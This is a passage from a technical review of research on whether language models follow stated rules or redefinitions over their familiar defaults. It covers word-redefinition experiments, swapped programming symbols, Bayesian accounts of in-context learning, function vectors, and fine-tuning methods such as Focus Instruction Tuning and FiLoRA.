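$$S(x) = \ln\frac{P(\text{target} \mid x)}{P(\text{distractor} \mid x)}$$

Interference is the amount by which the familiar word lowers this score, compared with the average over several neutral words:

$$\Delta = \overline{S}_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{conflict}}$$

On the doctor item, the 2-billion-weight tuned Gemma 2 model scored about 16.6 with neutral words and 8.0 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.6. These scores mean that "forest" was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" with neutral words, and about 3,000 times as probable when the redefined word was "doctor". The usual meaning of "doctor" greatly reduced the ratio, but "forest" remained far more probable than "hospital".

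Interference is therefore not an error rate, because a model could show it on every item without ever preferring the distractor. Wang compared the probabilities of two given answers and did not let the models write freely, so the averages don't show how often the old meaning would have produced a wrong answer.

The full test had 176 items, each presented in four kinds of prompt, such as a glossary entry or the rule of a game. Wang ran it on 11 open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo and Mistral families, which date from 2023 and 2024, so none was a frontier model in 2026.

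Average interference was positive in all 11 models and ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, so a familiar association typically reduced the target's advantage over the distractor by a factor of between 4 and 15. However, about a fifth of the individual measurements showed no interference or a negative amount.

### Stronger preferences, more interference

Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the distractor when the prompt contained no redefinition, and tested whether a stronger preference predicted more interference. The last column of the table gives the increase in interference per unit of preference, with both measured in natural logarithms.

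| Kind of redefinition | Example | Distractor | Average interference | Increase per unit of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | "hospital" | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 2.54 | 0.185 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 1.16 | 0.026 |

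The increase is clear for every kind of redefinition except opposites, where it is too small to distinguish from zero. The items with opposites asked for "a synonym of" the word, while all the others asked for a related word, so the difference could come from either the question or the kind of redefinition.

If the new definition had no effect, each extra unit of preference for the distractor should add roughly one unit of interference. Each extra unit actually added only 0.15 to 0.20, so the definitions removed most, but not all, of the old preference's effect.

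This supports the view that a stronger default is harder to override. Wang's neutral words also provide a control that the GPT-3 experiment lacked, since they show how well a model applies a definition when no familiar meaning competes with it.

Wang's statistical model, which also takes account of features such as word frequency, estimates that larger size and instruction tuning each reduce interference. The averages for individual models suggest that the two work together:

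| Model family | Version | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion weights) | Base | 2.31 | 2.71 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion weights) | Instruction-tuned | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion weights) | Base | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion weights) | Instruction-tuned | 2.56 | 1.31 |

In both families, interference rose with size in the base models and fell with size in the tuned ones. OpenAI's models also did better on AmbiBench when they were both large and tuned. Two families is a small sample, but their base and tuned versions are known to be closely matched, which is not known of OpenAI's.

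### One sentence can reverse a redefinition

Later text may cancel a redefinition that worked at first. In an experiment by Goworek and Dubossarsky, one ordinary sentence about a mouse cancelled an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse". The experiment covered 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. On average, the instruction alone raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter", where "mouse" would normally go) from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the normal word from 18% to 2%.

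What happened next depended on how the intervening sentence used the two words:

| Sentence after the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" | Effect on a test sentence about a mouse |
|---|---|
| Uses "letter" where "mouse" belongs | Almost no change |
| Uses "letter" in its usual sense | "Letter" becomes less probable, but the preference does not reverse |
| Uses "mouse" in its usual sense | The preference returns to "mouse" |
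| Uses "mouse" where "letter" belongs | The preference returns to "mouse" |

Goworek and Dubossarsky found the same general pattern on 56 of the pairs when the instruction covered "the rest of this conversation". The rule lost its effect after the intervening sentence even though it still applied, which counts against the explanation that the model took the instruction to cover only that sentence.

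It is less clear that returning to "mouse" was a mistake. The instruction covered how the model should interpret "letter", but the test measured which word it would produce. Someone who agrees to read "letter" as "mouse" has not necessarily agreed to write "letter" when they mean a mouse. One alternative wording applied the change only to reading the words, not to producing them. The pattern was again similar, so the model may not have made this distinction at all.

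Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only one model, a tuned Qwen2.5 that was not close to the frontier in 2026. Their prompts did not present the intervening sentence as an example to follow.

### Redefined words in translation

Both of these experiments measured probabilities. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) looked instead at the answers models write. They asked nine models to translate Mandarin sentences into English after giving one of the nouns a new meaning. For example, if the prompt states that the word for "programmer" means "apple", a sentence about becoming a programmer should be translated as one about becoming an apple.

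The words were 150 common nouns, such as animals, fruits and occupations. Without a redefinition, the models gave an accepted translation of the noun 85.6% of the time in a sentence that suited it and 71.0% of the time in one that did not. A missing "programmer" is therefore not always due to the new definition. When Wu and colleagues restricted their analysis to cases where the model had given the familiar translation without a redefinition, the results changed by only a few points.

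Each of the five versions of the prompt introduced the definition differently. The table gives the share of answers that used only the new meaning, averaged over the nine models. The new meaning came from a different category in the first experiment and from the same category in the second, such as one fruit for another.

| How the prompt introduced the definition | Different category | Same category |
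|---|---|---|
| Use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| A bare dictionary entry | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| A rule of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| A rule of a language game | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| Ignore any newly created rule | 59.7% | 63.4% |

The familiar meaning intruded in some answers. Across all versions of the first experiment, 19.0% of the answers used only the familiar meaning, but some of these were correct because one version told the models to ignore the new definition.

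As in Wang's test, the familiar meaning was harder to override when it was probably more established. Models used the new meaning for 70.9% of the most common words and 79.0% of the least common. They also used it more often when it suited the sentence (85.9%) than when the familiar meaning did (64.3%). Word frequency is only a rough guide to how strongly models default to a familiar meaning, because Wu and colleagues took it from a Chinese text collection rather than the models' training data.

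Models often had more trouble ignoring the new meaning than the familiar one. Seven of the nine used the new meaning more than half the time when told to ignore it. In every family with two sizes, the larger model used the new meaning more often, but this doesn't show that larger models follow instructions better, because the comparison combines prompts that asked for the new meaning with prompts that ruled it out.

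GPT-5.5, the only model in the test close to the 2026 frontier, was much better at telling these apart. It used the new meaning in 84.3% of its answers overall, but in only 29.1% when told to ignore it. Each version had the same number of prompts, so its rate on the other four must have averaged about 98%. When it reasoned before answering, it used the new meaning 0% of the time when told to ignore it and at least 99.7% of the time otherwise.

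Reasoning did not have this effect on the 8-billion- and 32-billion-weight Qwen3 models. It raised their use of the new meaning to 98.6% and 99.6% across all five versions. Even if they used it every time under the other four versions, they must have used it at least 93% and 97% of the time when told to ignore it to reach those overall rates. Reasoning made these models follow the definition more often, but not the instruction about whether to use it.

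The definition's wording and placement also matter to anyone who states a rule in a prompt. Changing "means" to "may mean" reduced use of the new meaning from 75.1% to 57.3%. Repeating the definition in the same place did not help, and with five copies in a row the rate fell slightly, to 71.7%. But putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised the rate to 86.6%, compared with 75.5% for two copies together in the middle.

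This higher rate was not always an improvement, because it also rose when the model was instructed to ignore the definition. This may be because the second copy contained only the definition, without the instruction to ignore it. The separated copies were also on their own lines, so the layout may have contributed as well as the position.

### Rules in formal notation

A formal rule leaves much less room for interpretation than a sentence such as "doctor means forest". In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models short programs in a simplified version of C and the mathematical rules that define what each symbol does. The models had to work out the final value of every variable.

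One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". Another kept the usual functions but replaced the symbols with characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script. As with Wang's neutral word, the model has to rely on the supplied rules but has no familiar meaning to set aside.

The table shows how often selected models got the complete answer right on 162 programs that people had written.

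| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek's tuned Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Most of the models did far worse when a familiar symbol had a new meaning than when the symbol was unfamiliar. QwQ solved 86% of the programs that used characters it had rarely seen, but only 7% when "+" and "-" swapped meanings. Almost all the models could match individual rules, including the swapped ones, to plain descriptions nearly perfectly, so failure to understand the notation can't explain the difference.

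These percentages probably exaggerate how often the model used the old meaning at any single step, because one mistake anywhere in a program is usually enough to spoil the final answer. If a program needs ten swapped operations and a model gets each one right 80% of the time independently, it will get the whole program right about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). A low score therefore shows that the model returned to the familiar meaning at some point, but it may still have followed the new rules at other steps.

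The form of the rules also made a large difference. The figures above are for rules that describe each small step of a calculation. With a less detailed notation, QwQ's score on swapped symbols rose from 7% to 71%, but o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%.

Thimmaiah and colleagues call all 11 models they tested frontier models, though most were small or budget versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, and it scored at least 97% with swapped meanings in both notations. On very long computer-generated programs, it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 39% with swapped ones and 47% with rare ones. Most of the drop also occurred with rare symbols, which have no conflicting meaning, so the main difficulty was the length of the programs and the unfamiliar rules.

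Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, gave 14 vision-language models images of finished games such as tic-tac-toe and asked who had won, either under the normal rules or under reversed ones in which three in a row loses. The boards were identical under both sets of rules, which controls for the possibility that the models misread the images. Average accuracy was 67.1% with normal rules and 52.5% with reversed ones, barely better than guessing between two players. When the prompt replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless tags "KAP" and "POM", the gap nearly disappeared (65.4% and 63.1%), but it returned when the prompt explained that "KAP" was the favourable outcome. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent of the commercial models, had gaps of less than two points in tic-tac-toe, Reversi and Connect Four when they reasoned step by step.

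### What carries over to naming a feature

Wang's distinction between probabilities and answers applies to feature accuracy, which counts only the most probable label. Even when text-davinci-002 labelled nearly every review by topic, sentiment could still have lowered the probability of the right label. This would matter most when the named feature is hard to judge, such as the length of a 41-word review when the cutoff is 40 words.

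Judging by the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable current model is unlikely to keep sorting reviews by sentiment, as text-davinci-002 did, simply because sentiment is familiar. Both models almost always applied rules that conflicted with much more basic knowledge. But their success rates can't serve as estimates of feature accuracy, because neither model first saw sixteen examples whose labels also fitted the old rule, and replacing the meaning of a word is a different task from attending to a different property of a text.

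The effect of a single sentence in the mouse-and-letter test is less worrying for underspecified prompts than it seems, because their demonstrations don't contradict the instruction. These demonstrations are more like the sentence that used "letter" to mean a mouse, which left the redefinition intact.

Meaningless tags and unfamiliar symbols reduced errors because they had no usual meaning to interfere with the stated rule. This is another reason to avoid label words that also suit the default, such as "good" and "bad" for short and long reviews. Repeating the rule after the demonstrations, next to the text the model has to label, may also help. The translation results suggest this, but those prompts had no demonstrations between the rule and the sentence.

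## What does the instruction change inside the model?

In theory, an instruction changes the relative odds of the rules that fit the demonstrations. Some researchers have looked for its effect in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. They disagree about how much an instruction and a set of demonstrations for the same task rely on the same parts of the model. None of them traced what happens inside the model when an instruction naming a feature overrides the model's default in the two-feature test, so we can only infer how their findings apply to that test.

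### In-context learning as inference about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers the kind of document. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred the concept continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

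The model's prediction is an average over the possible concepts $c$, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c}P(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\,P(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding examples moves the prediction towards the one the right concept would give. They also trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. These models learned from examples in the prompt, but models trained on documents from a single concept did not. Real training text is much messier, so these results show that the mechanism is possible, but not that GPT-3 or any later model works this way.

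Their prompts contained only examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* treats the instruction as a separate piece of evidence. With topic and sentiment as the only candidates, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{topic}\mid I,D)}{P(\text{sentiment}\mid I,D)}=\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{topic})}{P(\text{sentiment})}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\prod_{n}\frac{P(x_n,y_n\mid\text{topic})}{P(x_n,y_n\mid\text{sentiment})}}_{\text{demonstrations}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(I\mid\text{topic})}{P(I\mid\text{sentiment})}}_{\text{instruction}}$$

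Here $I$ is the instruction, $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the text and label of demonstration $n$. The prior odds represent the model's default. (The test text contributes a similar factor, omitted here.)

The factor for each demonstration has one part for the label and one for the text:

$$\frac{P(x_n,y_n\mid\text{topic})}{P(x_n,y_n\mid\text{sentiment})}=\frac{P(y_n\mid x_n,\text{topic})}{P(y_n\mid x_n,\text{sentiment})}\times\frac{P(x_n\mid\text{topic})}{P(x_n\mid\text{sentiment})}$$

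When the demonstrations are underspecified, both rules predict the same label for every text, so the label part is exactly 1 for each demonstration, and the product over sixteen demonstrations is also 1. This is true even if the learner assigns some probability to wrong labels, as long as that probability is the same under both rules.

The text part equals 1 only if the texts are equally likely in both kinds of task. This may not quite hold for the film and restaurant reviews, because a list that mixes the two looks a little more like a task of sorting by source than a list of film reviews alone would. Xie and colleagues also found that longer examples helped, which means that both the texts and the labels provide evidence. If the evidence from the texts is negligible, only the prior and the instruction affect which rule is more probable.

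### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model's prior odds favor sentiment over topic by 20 to 1 and over final punctuation by 2,000 to 1. The user names either topic or punctuation as the task, in wording that is 200 times as likely to introduce the named task as to introduce sentiment classification.

| | Topic | Final punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of the feature against sentiment | 1 to 20 | 1 to 2,000 |
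| Sixteen underspecified demonstrations | × 1 | × 1 |
| Instruction that names the feature | × 200 | × 200 |
| Odds after the prompt | 10 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Probability of the named feature | 91% | 9% |

The same instruction overrides one default but not the other. To reach odds of 10 to 1 for punctuation, the user would need wording that is 20,000 times as likely to introduce a punctuation task as a sentiment task. A vague instruction such as "Classify these reviews" is about equally likely to introduce either task, so it would change almost nothing.

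Repeating the instruction would not raise its factor. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* counts repeated copies as one piece of evidence because the writer chose the wording only once. This fits the translation experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which five consecutive copies of a definition worked no better than one.

The 91% is the probability that the task is topic, not the share of reviews labeled by topic. On a disambiguating test example, the topic label is more probable whenever the odds exceed 1. A perfect Bayesian learner with the odds in the table would therefore label every review by topic in one case and none by punctuation in the other. But text-davinci-002 sorted 18.9% of reviews by length, so its odds must have varied between reviews or between sets of demonstrations, or it must have misjudged some of the texts.

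### How well the account fits

On a logarithmic scale, the factors become terms that add, and there is some good evidence for this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked a tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights whether it would make various statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissist. The researchers also added a vector to the model's activations to push it towards or away from the persona, which they interpret as changing the prior.

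A formula that added the two effects to the log-odds predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. Each additional example had less effect than the one before, which would not happen if the model treated the examples as independent evidence. The prompts had no instruction that named the persona, so the result supports adding the two effects but does not test the formula's instruction term.

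Davinci's share of topic labels fell from 43.9% without the topic instruction to 22.4% with it, which is much harder to explain. If we treat these shares as odds, the instruction must have been about 2.7 times as probable under sentiment as under topic.

That is possible if davinci treated the instruction as a clue to the kind of document, but the account doesn't predict the factor of 2.7, which we only get by working backwards from the result. A formula with a free number for every instruction can fit any outcome. We could estimate the factor separately by placing the instruction after demonstrations that clearly follow topic, then after ones that clearly follow sentiment, and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the instruction's wording.

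More generally, the odds formula is at best an approximation. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Roughly, such a learner cannot expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction before it has seen new data.

### Stated information in current models

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compared recent models with a Bayesian predictor. Each prompt listed a few numbers drawn around an unknown mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next one. The prompt also described where the mean probably lay, for example as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10.

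The researchers measured the value of a description by how many extra sample numbers would reduce the error as much. With a standard deviation of 10, the description reduced the Bayesian predictor's error as much as about 35 extra numbers would. None of the five models tested without reasoning got a third of that value. Four of the six models tested with reasoning, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, came close to the Bayesian predictor's accuracy.

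This task requires a calculation rather than a choice between features, so the size of the shortfall doesn't apply here. But the task does show that a model can give far too little weight to a precise statement in its prompt. In the odds formula, this would mean that the instruction factor is too small.

Nguyen and colleagues then told three models that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. The description's value to the Bayesian predictor fell from about 35 to 5, and nearly all of the remaining value came from checking the description against the sample numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the predictor with reasoning but reached only about 1 without it.

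They recommend giving demonstrations alongside any instruction that may be wrong, so that the model can check the instruction against them. Demonstrations that fit more than one rule reveal only some errors. If the labels fit both topic and sentiment, the model can detect an instruction that names length by mistake, but not one that names topic when the user meant sentiment.

### Function vectors from demonstrations and instructions

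The odds formula describes a model's behaviour but not how the model produces it. Language models process text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. A function vector is a sum of the outputs of a few heads. When researchers add it to a model's activations, the model performs a particular task.

Earlier researchers had extracted these vectors only from demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions. For demonstrations, it works like this:

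1. Give the model prompts with ten solved examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and average each head's output over prompts that it answers correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. Repeat this for every head.
4. Choose the 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks, and add together their average outputs for the task in question.

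For instructions, the researchers replaced the ten examples with a sentence such as "Map country names to their capitals". This left no answers to shuffle, so their uninformative prompts used random tokens, extracts from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks, matched to the real instruction in length and probability.

They then added the vectors to prompts that didn't reveal the task. When the tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights saw only a question such as "Egypt", it gave the intended answer 7.7% of the time, averaged across about 50 tasks. Instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Real instructions raised the same Llama model's accuracy to 85.1%, so the vectors carried much, but not all, of the information about a task.

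The model mostly used different heads for demonstrations and instructions. The last column of the table shows the overlap we would expect if each set of 20 heads were chosen at random.

| Model, both base and tuned | Heads in the model | Shared heads in the two top 20s | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 672 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 |

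The overlap is small but far above chance. The top demonstration heads had average effects about two to five times as large as those of the top instruction heads in these models, which suggests that the effect of an instruction is spread more thinly across the model.

In three of the four models, adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone. The exception was the base version of the larger Llama, where the researchers think they added the vectors at an unsuitable layer. Adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain came from making a larger change to the model's activations. The gain therefore doesn't by itself show that the two vectors carry different information.

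Instruction vectors worked better in tuned models than in base models. When Davidson and colleagues added vectors from tuned models to the matching base models, accuracy rose substantially in three base models, but not in the Llama 3.2 models. The three that improved could evidently perform many of the tasks when given the right signal, but formed a weaker signal when they had only the instruction. Davinci may also have been able to perform the task but formed too weak a signal from the instruction.

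However, these newer base models did follow simple instructions. The base version of Llama 3.1 averaged 76.7% with the five instructions that worked best for it on each task, not far below the tuned version's 85.1%. The prompts contained no demonstrations that fit a rival rule, which probably made the instructions much easier to follow. The researchers also left out sentiment and news-topic classification, the tasks closest to the film and restaurant reviews, because the instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer.

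### Heads that describe the task in words

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap by selecting heads differently. They translated each head's output into the words it promoted most strongly, then selected the heads whose words described the task. One head in the tuned Llama 3.1 model promoted "cities" both when an instruction asked for a capital and when the prompt showed only examples. On average over 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads.

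The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer. A head also needed only one suitable word among its top ten in 10% of the prompts to count as descriptive, which is a fairly low standard.

These heads affected the answers. They were more active in prompts that the model answered correctly, and when Yang and colleagues strengthened them in prompts that had failed, the model got some of those right. The researchers attribute some failures to ambiguous examples that activate a competing task, such as giving a product's country instead of its producer. Naming topic as the feature to use could similarly strengthen the model's representation of topic until it outweighs that of sentiment.

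### Finding the example that decides

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a prompt affected the answer, could identify the one example that decided between two rules. The other examples in the prompt fitted both rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" fits both adding two letters and doubling, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" fits only adding two. The researchers trained six models on these tasks, using prompts without instructions.

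The most reliable method was to erase each example in turn and measure how the answer's probability changed, but even this often failed. On three of the five ambiguous tasks, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights followed one rule at least 98% of the time without the deciding example, and erasure ranked that example first only 50% to 56% of the time. Ye and colleagues explain that when the right rule is also the model's default, erasing the deciding example changes little because the model would have given the same answer anyway.

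The model's default preferences can't fully explain how often erasure succeeds. Those preferences were similarly mild on the other two tasks, where the model used its preferred rule 65.5% and 68.5% of the time, but erasure succeeded 92.2% of the time on one and 51.1% on the other.

Si and colleagues compared prompts with and without the instruction. This is also a form of erasure, and it has the same weakness when the instruction names the default feature.

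## Can a model be trained to use whichever feature is named?

Training can make a language model better at choosing between features, but the two main experiments trained different abilities. Tamkin and colleagues trained davinci to work out the right feature from examples. In *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) trained models to use whichever feature the instruction names, which is much closer to what a user wants.

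Both experiments used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset. The effect of this training remains when someone else writes a new prompt.

### Training davinci on AmbiBench

Tamkin and colleagues grouped AmbiBench's six tasks into three feature pairs. They fine-tuned davinci on the four tasks from two pairs and tested it on the two tasks from the third, repeating this so that each pair was held out once. For example, the model tested on negation and proper nouns was fine-tuned only on subjects, locations, pronouns and religious leaders.

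The training set had 272 prompts, 68 for each of the four tasks. Each prompt contained between 4 and 20 labelled sentences, for a total of roughly 3,300. Each test used 240 prompts from the held-out tasks, which keeps the standard error to about three percentage points.

After this small amount of training, davinci caught up with text-davinci-002 on all three held-out pairs. With up to eight examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned models seemed to do better than text-davinci-002, though they still fell short of the ideal learner.

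As a control, the researchers fine-tuned davinci on similar prompts in which only one feature varied. If location determined the labels, one prompt might mention both indoor and outdoor places but only human subjects. Another might mention only animals, so the training data still covered the same range of sentences overall. Fine-tuning on these prompts didn't improve the model at all.

The control model learned to answer X or Y, became used to the sentence templates, and received extra training, so these alone do not explain Davinci's improvement. The control model lacked practice with a second feature that also varied but did not determine the label.

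Tamkin and colleagues are right only in a loose sense to call ambiguity the crucial ingredient. The two features varied independently, as in the twenty-sentence tests, so only about four of the 272 training prompts would still have been ambiguous after the last sentence. The model therefore had a lot of practice at using later examples to resolve an ambiguity, but almost none with prompts whose examples left it unresolved.

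The fine-tuning prompts also seem to have left out the feature's name, like the prompts in the twenty-sentence tests. The result therefore shows that davinci learned to make better use of examples. The researchers don't report testing the fine-tuned model with named features, so we don't know whether it would have sorted by negation if the instruction had included the word "negation".

The held-out features were new, but their sentences were similar to the training sentences. Nearly all the templates place someone in a location, and the proper-noun sentences reuse the professions and indoor locations from the subject-and-location sentences. It is unclear how far the skill would carry over to real reviews.

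Tamkin and colleagues also use the result to explain why text-davinci-002 was so good at learning from examples. OpenAI had reported that some of its tuning data combined instructions with a few solved examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, the model could have learned to use the examples to work out what they meant. The experiment makes this plausible because a few hundred ambiguous prompts with examples were enough to teach the skill, but it can't show that OpenAI's data contained such prompts.

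Newer models may not need this training for simple cases. Yang and colleagues gave a model pairs of numbers and asked it to pick one from each. When the examples fitted both "pick the first number" and "pick the even number", the model picked the even number 0% of the time. When the even number was not always first in the examples, the model picked it 94% of the time without any fine-tuning. The 0% is not really an error rate, since nothing in the ambiguous prompts favoured even numbers.

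### How Focus Instruction Tuning works

Lamb and colleagues first posted their method, Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), in October 2024. It starts with a dataset in which each text has a core feature, $C$, that should determine the answer, and a spurious feature, $S$, that may influence the model but shouldn't. A focus instruction tells the model to use one of these features, ignore one, or do both. The wording varies. For example, an instruction may say "Direct your attention solely to" a feature or "Exclude" it "from your evaluation".

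In an example question from Lamb and colleagues' presentation, an old man in a park is trying to help a younger man remember details of a party, without much success. The question is who has trouble remembering things, and the options are the younger man, the old man, and "Cannot answer". The context identifies the younger man, while a stereotype about age suggests the old man, so the target answer depends on the instruction.

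| Instruction | Wording, slightly shortened | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on $C$ | Answer from the context alone | The younger man |
| Ignore $S$ | Ignore age | The younger man |
| Focus on $C$, ignore $S$ | Answer from the context alone, ignore age | The younger man |
| Focus on $S$ | Focus on age | The old man |
| Ignore $C$ | Don't answer from the context alone | The old man |
| Focus on $S$, ignore $C$ | Focus on age, don't answer from the context alone | The old man |

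The fifth row differs from the others. Its instruction, not to rely on the context alone, doesn't mention age, so "the old man" follows only if age is the only alternative to the context. The main results exclude this instruction and cover the other five, along with prompts that have no focus instruction.

If $y_C$ is the answer that the core feature supports and $y_S$ the one that the spurious feature suggests, the target for a focus instruction $I$ is

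$$y_{\text{focus}}(I)=\begin{cases}y_C & \text{if } I \text{ says to focus on } C \text{ or ignore } S\\ y_S & \text{if } I \text{ says to focus on } S \text{ or ignore } C\end{cases}$$

Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that answer more probable, given the text $x$ and the instruction. In symbols, this is ordinary supervised training with a target that depends on the instruction:

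$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,I}\left[-\ln p_\theta\big(y_{\text{focus}}(I)\mid x, I\big)\right]$$

The training works because the same text appears with different targets, so a model can do well only by using the focus instruction. Suppose half the training prompts about the two men require "the younger man" and half require "the old man". A model that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A model that uses the instruction can give the right answer a probability of 0.95, which reduces the loss to about 0.05.

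Unlike the full rules that Si and colleagues wrote, "Focus on age" doesn't specify which answer goes with which age, so the model has to learn this from the training data or already know the stereotype. When told to focus on a feature that FIT did not cover in training, the model must itself supply the connection between that feature and the answer.

### What the tests of FIT found

Lamb and colleagues tested Mistral, Llama and Vicuna models on BBQ, an existing set of questions for detecting social bias. The tests covered characteristics that had appeared in training and ones that had not. They measured how often a model's answer matched the target for the instruction it was given, which is the same idea as feature accuracy.

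The researchers conclude that FIT lets models adjust their answers to reduce social bias, including kinds of bias they had not trained on. They also report that it:

- works with focus instructions in new wordings;
- works across model sizes;
- transfers to a version of BBQ in which the models write out their answers;
- does not reduce the models' general ability to follow instructions.

The finding on new wordings is particularly useful, because Si and colleagues tested only one wording per feature. The evidence on unseen features is narrow, because social characteristics are much alike. A model that has learned to ignore age when told to might well ignore religion when told to, but sorting reviews by length or punctuation is a different kind of task.

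### Whether ordinary instruction tuning is enough

Lamb and colleagues argue that FIT is needed because instruction-tuned models often still rely on spurious features from their training data. In an example from their presentation, a woman and a man interview an engineer, and she asks about algorithms while he asks about behaviour. When asked who was unable to ask technical questions, the ordinary instruction-tuned model answers "The woman". The FIT model, told to ignore gender, correctly answers "The man".

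In this illustration, the FIT model differs from the ordinary model in two ways. It had extra training, and it was instructed to ignore gender. To find out whether the training was necessary, one would have to give the ordinary model the same instruction.

The BBQ tests make a better comparison. Lamb and colleagues tested each of the three models under the same six conditions with a few solved examples in the prompt instead of FIT. They also tested models fine-tuned on FIT's target answers, apparently without the focus instructions that explain them. Such a model would be trained on the same question with contradictory answers and no explanation, so comparing it with a FIT model separates the effect of the instructions from that of the extra data.

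An average over the six conditions could still be badly misleading. In four of them (no focus instruction, focus on $C$, ignore $S$, and both together), the target is the correct answer to the question. A model that always answered correctly and ignored the focus instruction would get full marks on those four, so it would average 67% even if every test question set the context against the stereotype.

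Only the two conditions in which the model is told to focus on the spurious feature require it to override a correct answer. They are the closest equivalent of telling text-davinci-002 to sort reviews by punctuation, and FIT and plain prompting should be compared on them. They are also the least useful in practice, since hardly anyone wants stereotyped answers. But they help test whether the model follows the instruction, because a model that answers correctly after "ignore age" may have followed it or may never have used age.

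The comparison is also inconclusive for current models. The three models tested were much less capable than the best models of 2026, and the redefinition tests on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that strong models can follow a stated rule without special training, even when it conflicts with a familiar one. Prompting alone might now achieve much of what FIT was designed to do.

### Changing the model's internal pathways

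The most direct follow-up, *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to models that handle images and sound as well as text. Chung, Han and colleagues object that FIT covers only text features and judges success only by the model's answers. They argue that an instruction could change an answer without changing which information the model used to reach it.

Their method builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a LoRA correction of rank 8 has only about 66,000. FiLoRA trains a separate correction for each kind of evidence, such as the meaning of a text or the appearance of an image, and uses the instruction to decide how strongly each one applies:

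$$W' = W + \sum_{g} \gamma_g(I)\,\Delta W_g$$

Here $W$ is an original weight matrix, $\Delta W_g$ is the correction for evidence of type $g$, and $\gamma_g(I)$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends only on the instruction $I$. If the instruction is "ignore the poster's colours", the gate for visual appearance should be close to 0 and the gate for the plot close to 1.

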